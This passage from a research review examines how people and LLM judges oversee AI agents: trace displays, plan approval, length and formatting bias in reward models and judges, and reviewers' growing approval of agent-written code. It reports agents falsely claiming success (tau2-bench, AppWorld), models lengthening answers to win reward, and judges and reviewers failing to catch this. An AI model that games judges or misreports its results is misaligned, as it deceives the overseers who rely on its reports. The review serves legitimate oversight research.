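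The differences between the summaries are less certain than the percentages suggest. Participants made only 23 judgements of wrong answers with each summary, and got 9, 12 and 15 of them right. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, and only two tasks in each set had wrong answers, so participants may have done better with the requirements list because its errors were easier to spot.

Participants also spent the most time on tasks with the requirements list, and they consulted the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They may have caught more errors because they looked harder. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

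When participants ranked the three summaries and the original Magentic-UI display, they liked the original least but thought it would be best for checking an answer because it had the most detail. The second study did not test this belief, since nobody worked from the original display alone.

### Requirements and assumptions beside the trace

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a combined display, which kept the whole trace and added a short summary, requirements, assumptions and highlights. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants could click on a requirement or assumption to see the relevant part of the trace.

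Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four answers with each display, had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

| | Ordinary trace | Combined display | Effect size *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
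| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The effect size, Hedges' *g*, expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (average with new display − average with old display) / *s*.

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results are spread, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. With *s* at about 62 seconds and *J* at about 0.97, *g* is −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

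The intervals are very wide. The new display probably helped people find errors faster, but the study does not establish this, because the data on speed are compatible with anything from a large improvement to a slight slowdown. The interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes zero. It is based on 22 judgements by at most twelve people, and it was one of several comparisons, any of which might have stood out by chance.

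Judging from the averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so showing the requirements and assumptions did not help them catch more errors in this sample. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

The new display may also have made reviewers' confidence less informative. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new display, they were about equally confident (4.71 when it was right and 4.82 when it was wrong). Reviewers' confidence would then not help a manager choose which approvals to recheck.

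#### Hand-made ticks and older models

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand. They followed the trace even where it was false, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, they gave it a green tick. An overseer could easily mistake the tick for an independent check, though it was based only on the agent's own account. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence.

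A working product would have to produce these lists automatically. It could introduce new errors, but a separate checker might also catch false claims that the hand-made lists repeated. The experiment therefore cannot show how well automatic lists would work.

The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and newer models have since replaced both. At least half of the answers that participants judged were wrong. People using a more reliable agent would see errors less often, and earlier research on complacency suggests that they would then check less, but these studies did not test that.

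### Approving plans and individual steps

Overseers can also take part while the agent is working. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps people trust an agent only when they should. In the study, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, with simulated tools, for six everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

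Three of the agent's initial plans were correct and three were flawed. He and colleagues counted a participant's trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups averaged about 50%, the score someone would get by trusting all six original plans. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones about 87% of the time, as often as they trusted the correct ones.

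He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by being clearly structured and covering most of what the task required. A participant who found the planning difficult "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Another complained that the plans were far too detailed and doubted that people needed to see them as long as the job got done.

Still, people were sometimes right to trust a flawed plan. With no human involvement, the agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time from an imperfect plan, but completed a holiday-booking task only 6% of the time from a perfect one. It usually failed the booking task because it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When He and colleagues compared people's trust with the actual results, all four groups scored about 65%, so taking part did not improve calibration by this measure either.

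People booking the holiday did better when they could check each of the agent's actions and approve or change it. Among those who could not edit the plan, this raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but more than three quarters of the bookings were still wrong.

Editing sometimes lowered the agent's success rate. In an alarm-setting task, the agent started with a correct plan and succeeded 95% of the time when left alone, compared with 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Across the study, participants reported a heavier workload and less confidence in the stages they worked on.

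He and colleagues varied both what people saw and what they could do. Someone who approves each action sees more of the agent's activity but can also correct it, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of seeing more steps. It does suggest that asking overseers to approve more actions does not reliably make their trust more accurate.

### Other displays of an agent's work

Some later studies of better displays had more encouraging results. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's trace into a visualization. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered questions about ten traces from real coding sessions, prepared both as ordinary logs and as visualizations. The results suggest that the visualizations made people better and more efficient at understanding what the agent did, finding errors and identifying their causes.

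These participants were answering a specific question about each trace, while an overseer usually has to decide whether there is anything to look for. A good visualization could make an error easier to find without making an overseer who is already satisfied more likely to search for it.

Checking can also increase trust. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people inspected a spreadsheet agent's work step by step, and those who checked more carefully trusted the output more. They may have reasonably trusted it more because they found that the work was good, or they may have been falsely reassured, like the people Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed who missed errors. Researchers would need to compare trust in correct spreadsheets with trust in faulty ones to tell which explanation is right.

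People who trust a model less may still rely on it just as much. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched a language model's claims about research papers with the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the display, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly.

A reviewer may also notice a problem and be unable to fix it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The method of oversight had more effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they could correct them. The aquarium task had a similar outcome for the three people who noticed the estimated price.

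### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the amount of an agent's activity while keeping the result the same, and no published study seems to have done so. The Microsoft studies and VibeTrace changed how people saw a trace, and He and colleagues changed how much people could intervene. It is still unknown whether an overseer would trust the same result more after 200 steps than after 20.

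Three studies come close. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, people agreed with an AI's recommendation about equally often whether they saw one line of reasoning or three, but they saw no record of actions. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had people rate their trust in an agent after reading simulated logs of a week's work. The final results were always correct, but the agent sometimes acted without required approval or kept making suggestions when the user had told it to act. The study varied the kind of activity, not the amount.

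The third study, *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), used votes on a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. The same answers won 57% of decisive votes when the text appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also point out that Buell and Norton's participants liked to see a website searching but did not value the service more when it searched more sites. Overseers of agents might likewise respond to seeing work being done and care little about how much is done.

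To test this, researchers could take a set of finished tasks, half of them right and half wrong, and make a short and a long trace for each. Both traces would have the same result, the same work report and any step that reveals an error. The long trace would add steps with no bearing on the result, such as searches that turn up nothing relevant. It would not add tests of the result, because passing them would be a good reason to trust the result more.

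Some participants would see only the number of steps. Others would see the full trace, with either plenty of time or very little. Comparing these groups would help separate the effect of trusting the agent too much from the effect of running out of attention.

| What participants see | If volume inflates trust | If volume exhausts attention |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps only | They accept more results, right and wrong, after long runs | Length makes no difference |
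| Full trace, plenty of time | They accept more results, right and wrong, after long runs | Length makes little difference |
| Full trace, little time | They accept more results, right and wrong, after long runs | They miss more errors in long traces |

Both effects could occur together, so researchers would need to record confidence and reading time as well as decisions. They should also include people who oversee agents at work. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners said they skipped an agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it, and a long trace may have little effect on people who don't open it.

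The experiment would need to be much larger than the Microsoft studies. If people accept 50% of wrong results after short runs and 60% after long ones, researchers would need about 385 judgements of wrong results for each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if each person made several judgements. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study had 24 judgements of wrong results for each display.

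## Experiments on language models as raters

Expert ratings are expensive, so developers often have language models do the rating. An LLM judge gives a verdict by following written instructions, such as to choose the better of two answers or decide whether an agent completed its task. A reward model gives only a number, which makes it convenient for training. Bias in these raters can do more harm than bias in one person. A manager's bias toward long reports affects only the reports that manager reads, but the same bias in a reward model can affect everything written by the models trained on it.

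### How a preference for length becomes a habit

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *R*, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula

P(A is preferred to B) = e^(*R*_A) / (e^(*R*_A) + e^(*R*_B))

fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the longer answer needs a score about 0.41 higher, because e^0.41 is about 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40.

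Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. Even if raters prefer the longer answer only 60% of the time, it gets the higher score every time, so a mild preference among raters can become a constant habit in the model. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from the original model, which limits the change but doesn't remove the incentive to write more.

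In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from this kind of training came from longer responses. They trained a small model, Llama-7B, on three sets of preferences.

| Preferences | Average length before training | Average length after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of answers to questions (WebGPT) | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
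| Upvotes on technical answers (Stack) | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| Automatically generated preferences between dialogues (RLCD) | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

The estimates in the last column come from comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. With WebGPT, almost none of the gain in reward remained.

They also tried replacing the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

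reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

With a target of 156 tokens, a 117-token answer receives a reward of 0.75 whatever it contains. Simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. With the ordinary reward model, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The simulated raters were language models that may have favoured longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model to each WebGPT question, the raters preferred it only 48% of the time, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained on length. Training on length must therefore have changed more than the length of the answers. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the reward models added little beyond a word count than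 it does that judges prefer answers simply for being longer.

The WebGPT reward model had learned little besides a preference for longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by length, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

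A training method can also make answers longer even if no rater prefers length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a flaw that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO, a method often used to train models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer receives less of it. This makes answers longer, especially wrong ones.

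*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that needed only a fact, a line of code or a brief request for clarification, and counted the characters in each response beyond the shortest sufficient answer. The median excess varied by a factor of about ten between models, so developers can evidently train a useful assistant without making it as wordy as the wordiest models.

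### When judges agree with people

People often prefer longer answers too, which makes it hard to tell whether a language model that prefers them is biased. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative-writing prompts. When the lengths differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. But the longer answers may have been better, so this result alone did not establish a bias.

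They therefore compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of conversations with people's choices. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had preferred the longer conversation, but much less often with those who had preferred the shorter one. On a measure of this difference, where zero would mean no verbosity bias relative to people, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

A judge's average agreement with people can hide a bias toward longer answers. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs. A judge that always chooses the longer one will agree with them 70% of the time without considering what either answer contains, and it will be wrong in all 30 pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

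Language models acting as judges may favour elaboration even when they resist crude padding. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Zheng and colleagues lengthened lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-4's preference for longer creative writing is therefore unlikely to be a response to word count alone.

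### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a developer could easily change the win rate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Asking it to be concise reduced its win rate to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

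They corrected for this by estimating how much each model's wins depended on length. For a model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, they modelled the probability that the judge prefers *m* as

logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(*d*/*s*) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x],

where logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference between the two models after allowing for the others. In the length term, *d* is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ is how strongly length affects the result. The tanh function levels off, so going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 matters less than going from none to 1,000. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other, with γ_x as the difficulty of the instruction.

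The length-controlled win rate is the average probability after setting the length term to zero:

100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x].

It estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions and 400 words longer on the other half. If the judge picks the model's answer 50% of the time when the lengths are equal and 80% of the time when the model's answer is longer, the model's raw win rate is 65%.

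1. The standard deviation of the difference is 200 words, so *d*/*s* is 0 on half of the instructions and 2 on the rest.
2. At equal length, the probability is 50%. Since logistic(0) is 0.5, the model and instruction terms are zero.
3. A probability of 80% requires a length term of 1.39, because logistic(1.39) is 0.80. As tanh(2) is 0.96, φ is about 1.44.
4. Setting the length term to zero leaves logistic(0) on every instruction, so the controlled win rate is 50%.

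If the judge had preferred the model 65% of the time at both lengths, φ would have been zero and the win rate would have stayed at 65%. The correction therefore lowers a model's win rate only if the model wins more often when its answers are longer.

With the correction, the GPT-4 baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked for concise answers to 51.6% when they asked for detailed ones. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes on pairs of answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters may favour longer answers too, but the higher correlation suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured length more than they did.

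The method assumes that people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. If the model in the example wrote 400 extra words only when it had something useful to add, a win rate of 50% would be too low.

A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting bad answers to a few characters, so that the formula would treat the losses as an effect of length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, its win rate was 3.7% by the raw measure and 25.9% with the simplest version of the correction. They added a safeguard that reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, which was still higher than the raw rate.

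### Filler and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five more recent models would prefer filler. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. Each judge's verbosity score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer in 72% of pairs and the shorter one in 28% would score +0.44.

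Soumik also ran a control that paired 25 long answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. The longer answer was more complete, so a good judge should prefer it. In another set, both answers in a pair had the same content, but one used formatting such as headings and bullet points and the other was plain prose.

| Judge | Preference for filler | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Preference for formatting |
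|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

In the paper's table, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer answers, which contradicts a passage describing all five judges as preferring concise ones. For the other three judges, 50 pairs are too few to be confident of a preference in either direction. If a judge never declared a tie, its score would have to be beyond about ±0.28 to be statistically significant.

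In the control, Claude and GPT-4o chose the complete answers almost every time, so their indifference to filler was not a general dislike of length. The control does not show whether Llama and the Gemini models were responding to completeness or to length, because a judge that simply liked length would also choose the complete answer.

Formatting had a larger effect than filler on every judge except Llama. It is an easy way to make work look thorough, but the judges' preference for it could be partly justified if headings make an answer easier to use. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the same pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge but GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, so their preferences are a rough guide to what readers want.

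More careful instructions increased the judges' preference for filler. When Soumik asked them to reason step by step and score the answers against several criteria, GPT-4o's preference for filler rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The same instructions raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of human-rated conversations, from 58% to 69.5%. A developer who checked only agreement with people would have missed the growing preference for filler.

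#### Newer judges

Later judges may be less biased on ordinary pairs of answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and measured verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them. It used MT-Bench with a single set of judging instructions and warns against concluding that the bias has disappeared from other tasks. Its measure also differs from Soumik's, so the difference between its 0.01 and Soumik's 0.44 does not show how much judges have improved.

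Reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. A correction meant to remove the link raised one model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 on data not used to fit the correction. These correlations do not prove bias, because the longer answers may also have been better.

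Length can be a reasonable clue when models differ in ability. On *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests agents on legal questions, models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (correlation of about 0.7). *Legal Research Bench* attributes this to the models' underlying ability. GPT-5.5 had the second-best accuracy with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. The experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Much of the extra text consisted of headings, background and explanations of undisputed points.

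A judge with no preference for length may still make more mistakes on long work. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, on six datasets. On three datasets, accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer, but on the others it peaked at a medium length or showed no consistent decline. The effect of length on a judge's accuracy therefore has to be measured for each kind of work.

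### Judging whole agent runs

Judging an agent's trace is harder than judging an answer, because the judge has to work out what happened in a system it usually cannot inspect. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that judges often marked down agents that answered directly and rewarded ones that made unnecessary tool calls. The judges also tended to reward retries that could not work. An agent trained on these judgments could learn to make unnecessary calls.

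These findings come from reading judges' mistakes, so they do not show how often activity alone changes a verdict. *BabelJudge* (2026) measures this by adding redundant, repeated steps to the end of a correct run and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version.

Judges can also be too harsh on long runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports an earlier analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing runs with expert ratings. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs may involve harder tasks, but these judges did not treat long runs as successes by default.

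A judge that is too harsh on long runs would distort comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents each succeed on 50 of 100 tasks, one with short runs and the other with long ones. If the judge accepts 85% of the short successful runs, 40% of the long successful runs and no failed runs, the agents' measured success rates will be about 43% and 20%. A developer could not fix this by correcting both scores with the same average error rate.

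#### What persuades newer judges

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 especially difficult runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, about what a judge would get by calling every run a failure.

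Overall, the judges accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and their most frequent mistake was accepting an incomplete task. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 30% of the failures in the difficult set, while GPT-4o accepted 83%.

The judges relied more on text than on screenshots. They normally saw the last five screenshots and a written record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Changing the number of screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness did. Removing the text altered 22.7% of verdicts and cut accuracy by 7.2 percentage points.

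Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's own narrative and are therefore easy to fool with a confident claim of success. But the text also included the agent's actions, which are legitimate evidence. Removing only the agent's reasoning led to a drop of 1.8 points, so much of the useful information seems to have been in its actions.

Asking several judges does not solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote among the best three improved accuracy by only about a percentage point. At least one of the judges was right in 99% of runs, but a vote could not identify which.

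### Judges and false success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether judges could recognise false success, using 9,876 traces of customer-service agents on tau2-bench, where a database shows whether, for example, a refund went through. The agents failed in 1,730 cases, and in 616 of those the closing message claimed an action that had not happened. In most of the other failures, the agent admitted the failure or handed the customer to a person.

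Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a balanced sample of traces and rated how likely it was that the agent had completed its task. Advani scored each judge by AUROC, which here is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen real success higher than a randomly chosen false success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

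No judge scored above 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and GPT-4o scored 0.49 on complete traces. Claude scored only 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

#### Confident language

Advani attributes these failures to confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower for traces with confident claims than for traces in which the agent admitted failure. Some difference is reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure. But in pairs where one agent falsely claimed success and the other admitted failure, the judges mostly gave more credit to the agent that claimed success, although neither had done the job.

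The judges had trouble telling from the tool results whether a task was complete, even without the agent's claims to mislead them, so confident language cannot be the whole explanation. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, Claude scored 0.61 and GPT-4o 0.55.

#### The volume of actions

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. The agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. They marked 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs as successes. Three judges saw lists of the agents' calls, sometimes with the task instructions, but not what the calls returned. The judges' best score was 0.54.

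Advani concludes that the judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. This would be the most direct evidence that activity volume misleads LLM judges, but the paper includes no measurement to support it. It does not relate the number of calls to the judges' verdicts or compare short and long versions of the same run.

One way to check the claim is to compare judges' preferences on easy and hard tasks. On the easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures 37. On the hardest, false successes averaged 51 and honest failures 34. If judges went by volume, they would favour the honest failures on easy tasks and the false successes on hard ones.

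The score of 0.54 is also weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because every AppWorld run they saw was a failure. Half were falsely marked as successes and half were honestly marked as failures. A judge that correctly called every run a failure, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. Claude's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 do show a problem, because they mean it usually rated the false successes as more likely to be complete than the honest failures.

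#### Simple classifiers

Much simpler programs separated the groups better. Advani trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in tau2-bench traces, and on the calls and call pairs in AppWorld. They scored about 0.83 and 0.95, respectively, on tasks they had not seen in training. In AppWorld, what the agent did was informative even if the amount it did was not. Repeatedly reading data and then declaring the task finished was typical of false success, while repeatedly trying to place an order was typical of honest failure.

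The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they learned from labelled examples, but they transferred poorly. A tau2-bench classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most 0.71. An organisation would need labelled failures from its own work to train a classifier, so it would still have to check some outcomes directly.

Advani reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes were apparently much more common in its test runs. The accuracy of the flags implies a rate of about 45%, compared with about 7% in the classifier's runs. At a 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only about 22% of false successes. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes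 are, so the classifier's score of 0.83, compared with the judge's 0.64, is better evidence for the classifier.

### Agents' confidence in their own patches

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the probability that a patch written by another agent running on the same model was correct. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder. The reviewing agent saw the task and the finished patch and could explore the code, but could not run the tests.

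| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | Average estimate when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

The reviewers' estimates also barely separated good patches from bad ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). The models predicted success slightly better before anyone had written a patch (AUROC 0.53 to 0.64), but the sample was too small to confirm the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is.

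Seeing more of an agent's activity usually made a reviewer less confident. In a separate test, reviewers followed unfinished runs and gave estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. This counts against the idea that activity always raises a model's confidence, but the drops did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, because they were about as large in both. Claude reviewers who saw the finished patches instead of the runs gave an average estimate of 61%.

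Asking reviewers to find bugs reduced their overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, a one-line patch meant to add a missing identifier to a book catalogue's search failed. The ordinary reviewer had thought the line looked right and given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results.

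For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so a developer could have got the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that looking for bugs revealed real problems. With only 100 tasks, though, this difference could be due to chance. Even with the instruction, all three models' estimates were far higher than the share of their patches that worked.

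## What happens to human review as agents produce more

Automated judges miss many of agents' failures, so organisations still depend on people to approve much of what agents produce. That amount is growing quickly. Anthropic reports, in its summary of the engineering post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, that the number of changes it merged into its code each day "grew more than tenfold", until the system that stores the code became its biggest development bottleneck. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub within two months of its release.

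### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a public target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company came close to the target after ten months, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

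The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and because the added requests were larger, the amount of code to read grew even faster. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved requests without comment. The fixed-attention model predicts this when reviewers have more items to review but no more hours. The study is therefore stronger evidence of exhausted attention than of inflated trust, although reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved.

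The share of changes that engineers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat, which is some reassurance about quality. But because the number of changes doubled, the same share means about twice as many reversals and fixes, and engineers can only reverse a change after somebody notices the fault. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools and encouraged them to experiment, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output.

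Studies of public code disagree about whether agents' work gets a lighter review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites some studies in which reviewers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones, and another in which they accepted Claude's and Codex's more often. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. In another, covering 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

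Those last two findings are compatible. Suppose reviewers give each of 100 human-written requests two rounds, or 200 in total. If they skip 40 of 100 agent-written requests and give the other 60 about 12% more rounds each, they do about 134 rounds. The average agent-written request then gets fewer rounds, even though the ones that people review get more. Extra rounds may also mean that the code needed more correction, not that reviewers were more careful.

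### Reviewers who approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same reviewers over time to find out whether individuals change, using public GitHub records from the first seven months of 2025. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents, including GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor.

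When each person's reviews are split into an earlier and a later half, approvals rise from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The increase is larger between the lowest and highest levels of reviewer experience.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
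| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Much of this drop came from reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points, who wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review. Reviewers whose approval rate hardly changed wrote slightly more comments than before.

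Even in the last tenth of reviews, about half only left comments, neither approving the change nor asking for a new version. The rise in approvals was clear only for Copilot's requests, at 9.1 points (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3). The intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor all included zero.

The median time from when a request was opened to when it was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier halves to 13.5 hours in the later ones. This figure includes the time a request waits before anyone reads it, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a more careful review. Yu, Jia and colleagues think requests waited longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time reading them, but GitHub does not record reading time.

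#### The comparison with human-written changes

A general decline in reviewers' standards would have raised approval rates for both agents' and human-written pull requests, but only the agents' rate rose. Yu, Jia and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written requests in the same projects for comparison. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human-written requests and 30.7% of the agents'. By June, they approved 29.1% of the human-written requests and were approving agents' requests about ten points more often.

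However, this comparison covers groups of reviewers. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of request, too few had enough reviews in both periods for Yu, Jia and colleagues to follow individuals. The requests may also have changed. If developers began giving easy fixes to agents and keeping the hard ones, approvals would rise for agents and fall for people, even if every reviewer kept the same standard. The median size of the agents' requests did not fall, but size doesn't reliably indicate difficulty.

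Yu, Jia and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time, since agents improved during 2025. They fitted a model to each of 343 reviewers. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the calendar date for 46%, which suggests experience mattered more. But a person's later reviews always come on later dates, so the two effects are hard to separate.

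#### Justified trust, workload or habit

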